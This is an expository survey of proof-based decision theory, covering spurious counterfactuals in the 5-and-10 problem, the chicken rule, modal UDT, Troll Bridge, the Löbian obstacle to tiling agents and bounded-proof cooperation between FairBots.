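The statement the agent proved and acted on is true, but only because the agent acted on it. The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is a bad reason to take $5. Researchers call the proof spurious and the statement a spurious counterfactual. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if one did something that one does not do.

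Agents with less unusual tests have the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe such an agent in *Embedded Agency*. It looks for any proof that taking the 5 leads to some payoff *x* and taking the 10 leads to a smaller payoff *y*. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof and the 10 otherwise. If its search is long enough, it always takes the 5.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, works out exactly when this happens. The agent goes down a list of possible payoffs for each action, records the first one that PA proves the action would yield, and takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff comes first on each list. The first payoff matters because every box is true at height 0 of the chain, so the agent records whatever comes first. If the list for the 5 starts with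 5 and the list for the 10 starts with 0, the agent takes the 5 at height 0 and at every later height. If both lists start with 0, and ties go to the 10, it takes the 10.

Looking for short proofs first avoids spurious proofs in the case of the two bills, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. They also doubt that the problem goes away because a real agent is always a little uncertain about what it will do. For example, an agent might almost always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It could then reason that going right is a bad idea, because an agent with damaged circuits would get into other trouble. Every action now has a well-defined expected result, but this is a bad reason for the agent to always go left.

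### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov found a repair, which Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds into a complete agent. UDT is updateless decision theory, an approach proposed by Wei Dai in which an agent chooses a whole policy by asking what follows if its algorithm always adopts that policy. In the toy version there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just a single action. With the same halting oracle as the modal agents, the agent proceeds as follows:

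1. If PA proves that I do not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a payoff *u* such that PA proves "if I take *a*, I get *u*".
3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. The agent never uses it, because PA would then have proved something false. But the rule makes spurious proofs impossible. If PA proved both "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get nothing", it would also prove that the agent does not take the 10, and step 1 would then make the agent take it.

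Slepnev applies the agent to Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the second box alone or both. In the toy version, the predictor runs the agent's program. PA can then prove, from the environment's code alone, that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Because of the chicken rule, PA proves no other payoffs, so the agent takes only the second box.

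Benson-Tilsen later gave a short argument that an agent of this kind needs the rule. Suppose an agent is not committed to taking action *a* when PA proves that it won't. PA then proves, from the agent's code, that if it is provable that the agent doesn't take *a*, then the agent doesn't take *a*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take *a*. The argument doesn't depend on payoffs, so it seems to apply even when *a* is by far the best action.

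The drawback is that the agent must remain ignorant of its own behaviour, in that PA must never be able to rule out any of its actions. Benson-Tilsen describes this as sabotaging one's own self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities. The obvious version is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

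### Modal updateless decision theory

In 2014 Slepnev moved the construction into provability logic, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, and Benja Fallenstein developed the theory further. In Fallenstein's version, modal UDT has a numbered list of actions and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. It starts with the best outcome and checks each action in order for a proof that taking that action leads to the outcome. It takes the first action with such a proof. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes action 1.

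This agent has no explicit chicken rule and doesn't need one. If PA proved that the agent did not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent looks for proofs about the best outcome first.

In the two-bill problem, suppose taking the 5 is action 1. At height 0 the agent takes the 5. That falsifies "if I take the 5, I get 10", so from height 1 on the agent rejects the 5, finds that taking the 10 leads to 10, and takes it. If instead taking the 10 is action 1, the agent takes it at every height. PA can then prove that it does, and therefore proves the spurious statement "if I take the 5, I get 10". This does no harm because the agent already gets the 10. In general, the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Slepnev first wrote that the agent never proves them, and corrected this when a commenter gave an example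 of this kind.

To prove a more general result, Fallenstein defined a decision problem as a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), one for each outcome, where *a* stands for the agent's action and exactly one of the formulas is true. The action may appear outside a box in the problem's formulas, because an environment can run the agent. Outcomes may appear only inside boxes in the agent's formulas, because an agent that ran its environment would end up running itself. The fixed-point theorem then guarantees that every agent has a definite action and outcome on every problem.

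Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional, or fair, if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

This means that any two agents that act alike get the same outcome, however their programs are written. For every provably extensional problem, the optimality theorem guarantees a true sentence φ that can be written in GL without propositional letters. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus φ, it gets the best outcome any agent could get on that problem. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for proofs of limited length.

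The sentence φ is just the true list of what each action leads to. This may look like cheating, and the proof is indeed short:

1. Let *i* be the first action on the list that leads to the best attainable outcome. From φ and fairness, the agent can prove that taking *i* leads to that outcome.
2. Suppose that the agent found some other proof earlier in its search, saying that action *k* leads to outcome *j*. It would then take *k*.
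3. PA and φ are both true, so the agent would really get *j*.
4. But everything earlier in the search is either an outcome better than the best attainable one, or the same outcome from an action before *i*. Neither is possible, so there was no earlier proof, and the agent takes *i*.

The agent that took the 5 could also prove the truth about both bills, but still chose wrongly. The theorem shows that modal UDT doesn't make this mistake on any fair problem, provided it has enough information. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that some PA+n is always enough, as it is for predicting matches between modal agents, so no one has to supply a special φ for each problem.

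### Fair problems and evil ones

The theorem shows that there is a strong enough theory for each problem, but no single agent does well on every problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone described an "evil" problem for any given decision theory, and Fallenstein formalised it. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action that the given decision theory would take in this same problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action. An agent using the given decision theory therefore always gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that takes some other action gets the best. The problem is still fair, because an agent's outcome depends only on its action.

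On the chain, modal UDT with two actions, searching in PA, takes action 1 at height 0, action 2 at height 1 and action 1 from height 2 on, so it settles on action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. A version that searches in PA+2 can predict this, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But the PA+2 version has an evil problem of its own.

How much this matters depends on what one compares the agent with. A different program would have done better, but it seems the same agent could not have done better by acting differently, since the prediction would have matched the other action and the penalty would have applied to that action instead. One commenter argued that the winner is no wiser, and that the loser only lacks the answer to a computation chosen to be slightly too hard for it.

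Unfair problems are worse, because strengthening the theory may not help. Suppose one problem pays an agent if PA proves that it takes action 1, and another pays if PA proves that it takes action 2. The two problems are indistinguishable at height 0, so a given modal decision theory takes the same action in both there. PA can never prove that the theory takes a different action, so the theory loses at least one of the two prizes, though a program that always takes the rewarded action can win either.

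Problems like these are unfair because they can reward one program and not another when both take the same action. For example, one program always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 exactly when PA is consistent. Both take action 1, but PA can prove this only of the first, so only the first is rewarded. The difference arises because formulas that happen to be equivalent need not be interchangeable inside a box.

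Fallenstein used the example of fairness to defend toy models in general. Another researcher had proposed a decision theory based on "logical expectations" without defining them exactly. Fallenstein replied that one can argue about what such an agent would do but can't prove it. A fully specified model makes it clear that certain results need the assumption that problems are fair, and if the author omits it, someone else can show that the result is false as stated. The other researcher agreed.

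*A primer on provability logic* left open whether the program for matches between modal agents could be extended to UDT. By February 2015 researchers had an implementation, and they tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. In the program's output, modal UDT fell back on its default action. This contradicted a result the researchers thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof they found a mistake.

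### Troll Bridge

The theorem does not settle what happens when an agent's theory is too weak for its problem. *Troll Bridge* (Demski 2019) presents a case, due to Sam Eisenstat, in which such an agent proves something absurd instead of merely failing to prove anything useful.

An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. But a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Since PA is in fact consistent, the bridge is safe. The agent looks for the action with the highest provable payoff, and considers crossing first. Let D be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The argument, which PA can carry out, goes like this:

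1. Suppose that PA proves D, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. Together with D, this means that PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. Then PA also proves "if I cross, I get 10", since it proves anything at all about crossing. The agent looks for this statement first and crosses when it finds it, and PA can verify this too. So PA proves that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, and is inconsistent.
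4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves D, then D is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

The agent doesn't cross. Demski doesn't object to this, since an agent that relies on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. Nothing looks wrong to the agent, because it has proved exactly one payoff for each action. Fallenstein had earlier made the same complaint about a variant of the choice between 5 and 10 dollars.

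One commenter correctly objected that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent's code. If modal UDT considers staying before crossing, it stays at height 0 but crosses safely at height 1 and every greater height. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to suit the agent. Here, if the troll blows up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent, the agent ends up staying again.

The problem is fair by Fallenstein's definition, contrary to a second complaint, because the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on whether PA is consistent, which is the same for every agent. The optimality theorem therefore applies, and modal UDT crosses if it searches for proofs in PA+1. The troll that checks whether PA+1 is consistent stops this agent too, but the agent would cross if it searched in PA+2.

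Demski's stronger case is an agent that weighs probabilities. It assigns probability 0 to anything PA refutes, and its chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves D and the agent crosses. Its expected payoff from crossing was −10, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves D. The agent refuses to cross even if the payoff from an explosion is only −0.000001, although it should be able to accept a small risk for a payoff of 10. This troll does react to the agent's reasons, so the problem is not fair in Fallenstein's sense, and the optimality theorem does not apply.

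Crossing at random now and then doesn't solve the problem if the troll punishes that too. An agent that learns by logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough.

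Some commenters thought the agent was sane not to cross. They argued that it crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which requires proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent theory can do that, so it should not cross. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players sacrifice their queens, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. In the discussion, Demski conceded that an odd-looking move can be real evidence of future mistakes, but not when the move looks bad only because one expects mistakes after it. Demski also granted that the purely logical agent might be sane by this standard. The probabilistic agent seems harder to defend, since it had no independent reason to think crossing was a mistake.

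Another commenter defined a crossing as "dumb" if the agent makes it even though PA proves it will turn out badly, and showed that nearly any agent then fails, however it evaluates actions. Demski thought that this definition begs the question against methods that don't rely on proofs, and that the troll should punish only what a decision theory's own defenders would regard as bad reasoning. Some defenders of proof-based agents accept that the agent's action can control whether PA is consistent, so they don't see Troll Bridge as an objection.

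### Implication or substitution

For fair problems, the agent could easily avoid all this by working out what the problem pays to a program that always takes the 10, rather than what follows from "I take the 10". That program really does take the 10, so the answer is not vacuous. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives the correct payoffs, but sets it aside because the aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

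Substitution requires someone to mark the places where the agent occurs in its environment. In Newcomb's problem, unless one knows that the predictor contains a copy of the agent, one changes the agent's action but leaves the prediction unchanged. A proof-based agent doesn't need these places marked. Slepnev notes that if the environment's code is scrambled, the agent still does the right thing as long as PA can prove the scrambled code equivalent to the original. Nesov had hoped that the chicken rule would yield a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, but concluded that anyone who can find and replace every instance of the agent has already solved the problem.

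Demski suggests that proof-based agents go wrong because they treat their own actions as observations, adding "I cross" to what they know and seeing what follows. Evidential decision theory evaluates actions the same way, and it has a well-known problem with a similar case. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that treats its smoking as evidence of the lesion will refuse to smoke, though refusing does not improve its health.

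So far nobody has a test that separates serious counterfactuals from spurious ones. One proposal was to reject "if P then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q on its own. Slepnev replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others can defeat this test. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Demski concedes that Troll Bridge may be too hard. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, still presents the choice between the two bills as a question about how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals.

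## Can an agent in this logic trust its own reasoning, or a successor's?

A proof-based agent might be able to build another agent, such as an assistant or a faster version of itself. Even an agent that builds nothing has a kind of successor in its future self, which will act on conclusions the agent hasn't reached yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem of trusting such successors in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted agents that "tile", where each agent can approve a successor that works on the same principles, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They also required that the parent be able to do this without predicting the successor's decisions. Otherwise there would be little point in building a successor cleverer than itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this requirement the Vingean Principle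 in *Understanding Trust*.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that the parent takes an action only if PA proves that the action achieves some goal G, and that the successor follows the same rule. Let b be the sentence "the successor takes action b". The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove

b → □(b → G).

To approve the successor, the parent needs b → G for every action the successor might take. The missing step is

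□(b → G) → (b → G),

or "if PA proves that the action achieves the goal, then it does". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves b → G. The parent therefore has to check each possible action for itself, which is what it hoped to avoid.

To see what goes wrong, let b be an action that would certainly ruin the goal G, so that b → G amounts to ¬b. If a successor takes b whenever it finds the required proof, then b ↔ □¬b. On the chain of heights, □¬b is true at height 0, so the successor takes b there. That makes □¬b false at every later height, so the successor never takes b again. The successor therefore takes b exactly if PA is inconsistent. It is in fact safe, but the parent can't prove this and refuses to build it.

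Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives more modest examples. An agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same theory as the agent. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent knows that A is provable but can't conclude A, so it must check the whole proof line by line. The agent can have the same problem without an assistant if it has a short proof that a very long proof of A exists. Letting the agent act on □A wherever it would act on A could fix both cases. A successor that acts independently is harder to handle, because the agent must endorse all the successor's future judgements at once.

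### A tower of theories

A parent that reasons in PA+1 can approve the successor above, since PA+1 proves ¬□⊥ and hence ¬b. More generally, the parent can trust any PA proof that a computation never does some particular thing, provided that each step can be checked mechanically. If PA proved such a claim and it were false, PA would also prove that the computation does that thing at some step, so PA would be inconsistent. Consistency isn't enough for other kinds of claim, so each level of the tower needs a stronger set of axioms, namely "if the level below proves A, then A" for every sentence A.

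The successor must be weaker than its parent. An agent using PA+3 can build one that uses PA+2, and so on down to PA. The agent using PA can't approve another like itself. Starting higher only postpones this, and infinite levels don't help, because the levels are numbered with ordinals and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. This is also at odds with self-improvement, since each generation can prove less than the one before.

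Still, the tower shows that Löb's theorem rules out full certification of a successor only when the successor's theory is as strong as the parent's. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reads the theorem more broadly, as forbidding full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. Proof assistants already make use of this difference in strength. *HOL in HOL* (2026) sorts results about the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL into two tiers. Plain Isabelle/HOL proves the first tier, including consistency results for a version of the logic too weak to express arithmetic. To prove the second, it needs the extra assumption that a large universe of sets exists.

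### Descending for ever

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two constructions in which the line of successors never ends and no agent falls below a fixed level of strength. One uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one consistent.

Here is a way to build such a sequence. Take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if x is the number of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then PA+(x−n) is consistent". Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by considering two cases:

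- If ZFC is consistent, so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all its axioms.
- If ZFC is inconsistent, let x be the number of the first proof of a contradiction. PA can check that proof, so Tₙ₊₁ amounts to PA plus "PA+(x−n−1) is consistent", which is just PA+(x−n). The extra axiom of Tₙ is that this theory is consistent.

PA must also rule out any x up to n, which it can do by checking finitely many numbers. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, there is no such x, and the extra axioms are vacuously true. The tower never reaches the bottom because it counts down from a number that doesn't exist. Successors still get weaker, but none becomes weaker than PA. The agents' trust in each other now depends on a claim about set theory unrelated to their work.

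The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory T. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

T is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms do nothing, so every theorem of T holds when κ is 0. That makes the axioms true when κ is 1, so every theorem holds for 1 as well, and so on.

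Suppose each agent acts only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. For the successor, these are the κ steps after it takes over. The parent can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ−1 of them, but it can check the step before the handover directly, which brings the total back to κ. The parent therefore approves a successor with the same theory and the same standard.

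The drawback is that the agent proves its safety only over a period of unknown length. Someone outside the system can see that κ could be any number, but T can't prove this. T can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because it could then prove its own consistency.

Weaver finds both constructions clever but thinks that they have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

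### Settling for less than truth

Weaver's own proposal lets the agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A. "Assertible" is a predicate added to PA, meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem because the system has no general axiom that assertible sentences are true. The system also has to do without the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences about assertibility.

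This rule covers some cases that acting on □A does not. For example, an agent might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. Or it might prove that PA proves A(n) for each number n, but be unable to conclude "A(n) for every n". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always draw that conclusion. Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA, with axioms that can be listed mechanically, can. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in this system". For any n, either A(n) is true and the system can check it, or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. So the system proves that it proves every A(n), and drawing the conclusion would give it a proof of its own consistency.

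Assertibility is only as reliable as the theory it is added to. PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but adding the assertibility predicate to it produces a theory that proves 0 = 1 is assertible. For successors that act, Weaver also needs an infinite sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, …, each one less than the last. Agent i may act if it proves that the action makes success "assertibly assertible", with κᵢ repetitions. No ordinary whole numbers form such a sequence, and Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard too.

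The 2025 forum post *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that a program could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. Its author expects the method to be brittle. One reason for caution is that at height 0 every action, including the terrible one, has a safety proof.

### Smullyan's reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan moved these questions from theories to people. In *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), reasoners believe propositions the way formal systems prove them. Smullyan's puzzles often take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." If k is "the native is a knight" and B stands for "the reasoner believes that", then k ↔ ¬Bk.

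A reasoner who is certain of never being wrong will now form a false belief. The reasoner thinks, "If I believed k, then k would be true, so I wouldn't believe it. Therefore I will never believe k. That is what the native said, so the native is a knight." The reasoner now believes k, which makes the native's statement false. Smullyan called a reasoner "modest" if the reasoner believes "if I believe A, then A is true" only for those A that the reasoner already believes. Löb's theorem places the same restriction on PA.

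Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asks which standard logics of knowledge and belief can survive such sentences. Löb's theorem applies to belief if the reasoner can consider sentences like "if I believe this sentence, then P" and belief obeys the three Löb conditions. The third condition then means that whenever the reasoner believes something, the reasoner believes that they believe it. (Logicians call this positive introspection.)

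KD45, the usual logic of belief, obeys all three. It also has the axiom ¬B⊥, which means that the reasoner never believes a contradiction. But a reasoner with this axiom does believe a contradiction, just as PA would be inconsistent if it proved its own consistency. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has the axiom KA → A, "whatever one knows is true", for every A, so by Löb's theorem the reasoner knows everything, true or false.

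One could reply that these logics don't contain such self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use one when they define common knowledge as a fact that everyone knows to be common knowledge. Unlike Löb's sentence, that definition never puts knowledge in the "if" part of a conditional, so S5 remains consistent with common knowledge added. The example is therefore less convincing than the point about what people can understand.

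Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up introspection. The reasoner still avoids contradictory beliefs, and what they know is still true, but they can believe something without believing that they believe it. In place of introspection, Ahrenbach requires that a reasoner who believes A does not believe that they fail to know A. A weaker version requires only that they do not *know* that they fail to know A.

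Löb's theorem no longer follows in either logic, but Smullyan's islander still leads to a contradiction for knowledge. Let S be a sentence for which S ↔ ¬KS is a theorem. If one knew S, S would be true, so one would not know it. This proves ¬KS, and therefore S. But one knows every theorem, so KS also holds, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower, after a 1960 paper by David Kaplan and Richard Montague. The argument doesn't use introspection, so dropping introspection doesn't block it. It doesn't apply to belief because Ahrenbach's logics don't assume that beliefs are true.

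Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that reason in these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can't use FairBot's argument, because it depends on Löb's theorem. But Payor's lemma requires only the two conditions these logics keep, so a group that follows Payor's rule might still cooperate.

### Proof or self-reference?

Much of the obstacle comes from requiring proof before acting. A proof-based agent can't build its successor unless it rules out height 0, however unlikely it is that PA is inconsistent. An agent that weighs probabilities could accept a very small risk. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a similar point about heuristic estimators, whose estimates can be overturned by later arguments. Such an estimator could plausibly raise its estimate of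 a quantity after learning that an argument for a higher estimate exists, without having seen the argument.

Demski and colleagues try to turn Armstrong's observation into positive results. Their agents maximise expected utility, so a parent only needs to expect that changing its successor would do no better than leaving it alone, rather than prove that the successor is always right.

They consider two versions of updateless decision theory. One, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because some policy without the modification behaves the same way. This is easy to prove but shows little about trust, since the agent decides everything at once.

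UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it has to rely on its other decisions. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, forgetting the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red, and would have done better to modify itself first. The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise. It also allows each modification to change the response to only one observation. The most awkward requirement is that the agent must know how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. Logical induction might supply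 a more realistic kind of self-trust, but they don't yet have a satisfactory version of UDT that uses it.

An agent that gives up proof avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but it still needs some reason to trust its later decisions. Some limits also come from self-reference alone. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) leaves open how guarantees about a language model's successors could last when the model repeatedly revises the process that produces them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of that process, in which a program called a gate accepts or rejects each proposed update. The gate must always give an answer, and it should accept an update exactly when the new program is better than the old one.

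No such gate exists. Suppose that a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and that the current program is bad. Someone proposes a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the replacement, it has accepted a bad program, and if it rejects the replacement, it has missed an improvement. The gate doesn't have to prove anything about itself, so a weaker standard of evidence doesn't help. Even a randomized gate that always halts has more than a one-third chance of error on some proposal.

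This limits progress more than safety, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad program. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result about gates is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. They also show that the guarantees hold again if the gate runs each of a finite list of candidates for a fixed time and judges only what happens in that time. The troublesome replacement then fails, because it can't finish running the gate before its time is up. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the score measured within the time limit rises at every step while the true score falls.

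## Does cooperation survive when proofs must be short?

The FairBot that cooperates with itself searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues wrote that their theorems would still hold under suitable limits on proof length. They described a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, but their argument that it cooperates with itself relied on a bounded version of Löb's theorem that they neither stated nor cited. Critch, Dennis and Russell still found it unclear in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) whether existing logic could supply bounded versions of all the modal agents.

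Critch (2016) proved that two copies of FairBot still cooperate when each can search only for proofs up to a limited length, as long as that limit is large enough.

### FairBot with a budget

FairBotₖ goes through every string of at most k symbols and checks whether it is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBotₖ. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it reaches the end of the list. In symbols,

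[FairBotₖ(X)] ↔ □ₖ[X(FairBotₖ)],

where □ₖA means "A has a proof of at most k symbols". This program always halts. It is also unexploitable at every budget, provided that its proof system proves only truths.

An agent with a very small proof budget can fail to prove even simple facts about its opponent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* gives the example of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. No proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters, so a CupodBot with that budget cooperates with DefectBot. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. Likewise, FairBotₖ cooperates with CooperateBot only if k is large enough.

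Most people first expect two copies of FairBotₖ to defect against each other, even when k is enormous. Each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other cooperates. The usual way to prove what a program does is to trace its steps, but these steps include checking every string of up to k symbols, so the trace would be far longer than k. A proof could try to skip the trace by appealing to the proof that the other copy finds, but that proof would have to appeal to another, and so on. It therefore seems that no proof of up to k symbols exists, in which case both searches would fail and both copies would defect.

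The proof can be a general argument about FairBot with any large budget, plus a line that fills in the value of k, so it does not have to follow the search. The general argument has a fixed length, and writing k in binary takes only about log₂ k digits, which is 20 digits for a budget of a million. The proof therefore hardly gets longer as the budget grows.

### Löb's theorem with lengths

Turning this into a proof requires a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. The obvious version, "if the system proves □ₖP → P, then it proves P", is false. The system proves □ₖP → P for any particular P and k, because there are only finitely many strings of up to k symbols. If one of them is a proof of P, then the system proves P, and so also □ₖP → P. If none is, the system can check them all and refute □ₖP, which also proves the implication. This holds even when P is a contradiction, so the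 obvious version would imply that every consistent system is inconsistent.

Critch avoids this by using a formula P(k) with a parameter and requiring one proof that covers all large values of k. Checking strings case by case can't provide such a proof. In the form needed for FairBot, Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem is as follows. Suppose that the system proves, for all k above some number,

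□ₖP(k) → P(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that, for every k above k̂, P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. In the general version, the hypothesis can limit proofs to f(k) symbols instead of k, where f is a computable function that grows fast enough.

The theorem depends on how efficiently the system can write proofs. Duclaux and colleagues list four assumptions behind it:

- The system can express every computable function.
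- It can write the number k with about log k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof need not repeat a long expression in full.
- If a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and this second proof is at most a constant times longer than ℓ.

The last and most demanding is a bounded form of the first and third Löb conditions, by which the system can check proofs and can prove that it can. Here e(ℓ) denotes the length of the second proof.

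The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, but with two budgets. The larger one is k. The smaller one, j, is (log₂ k)², which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log k but stays far below k. By the diagonal lemma there is a formula Q(k), roughly "if I have a proof of at most j symbols, then P(k)", for which the system proves

Q(k) ↔ (□ⱼQ(k) → P(k)).

Then, for all large enough k:

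1. The system proves Q(k) → (□ⱼQ(k) → P(k)) once, for every k. Filling in a particular k gives a proof whose length is about log k, up to a constant factor.
2. Suppose that Q(k) has a proof of at most j symbols. Then □ⱼQ(k) has a proof of about e(j) symbols. Chaining these two proofs with the one from step 1 gives a proof of P(k) with about log k + j + e(j) symbols.
3. If e(j) is at most some fixed power of j, this total is at most some fixed power of log k, so it is eventually smaller than k. The system therefore proves □ⱼQ(k) → □ₖP(k).
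4. By hypothesis, □ₖP(k) implies P(k). So the system proves □ⱼQ(k) → P(k).
5. This is what Q(k) states, so the system proves Q(k). It does so with one general proof, so each instance again costs about log k symbols, which is less than j. The system can verify this too, and so proves □ⱼQ(k).
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give P(k), once more by a general proof. Each instance has a proof of about log k symbols, well within the budget of k.

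For FairBot, let P(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates. The system can prove this from the program's code for every k at once, so the hypothesis holds. For k above k̂, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate.

In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause these agents' strange behaviour, and suspects that something similar could happen in reasoning systems other than formal logic. The proof supports the first claim but not the second, because every step depends on exact facts about what the system can prove.

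### Different programs, different budgets

Two copies with the same budget are a special case. Suppose FairBot with a budget of m meets FairBot with a much larger budget of n. Any proof about the opponent has to mention the opponent's program, which includes the number n. If n has more than m digits and no shorter description, the first FairBot can't write down the sentence it needs to prove.

Critch's solution is to give the agent extra room for complicated opponents. Let G be an increasing function. An agent Aₖ is G-fair if the system proves that Aₖ cooperates whenever there is a proof, of at most

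k + G(length of the opponent's source code)

symbols, that the opponent cooperates with Aₖ. Critch proves that if G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair agents A and B there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r. The agents may have different code and different budgets.

To see why, let P(k) be the statement "Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all m and n above k", and suppose P(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Filling in m and n to get a proof about a particular pair adds a multiple of log m and a multiple of log n to the length. Aₘ's basic budget of m covers the k/2 symbols and those needed to write m. The allowance G covers the symbols needed to write n, because Bₙ's source code contains n and is therefore at least that long. So Aₘ cooperates, and Bₙ does for the same reason. This establishes the hypothesis of the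 bounded theorem with f(k) = k/2, and the theorem then implies that the agents cooperate for all large enough m and n.

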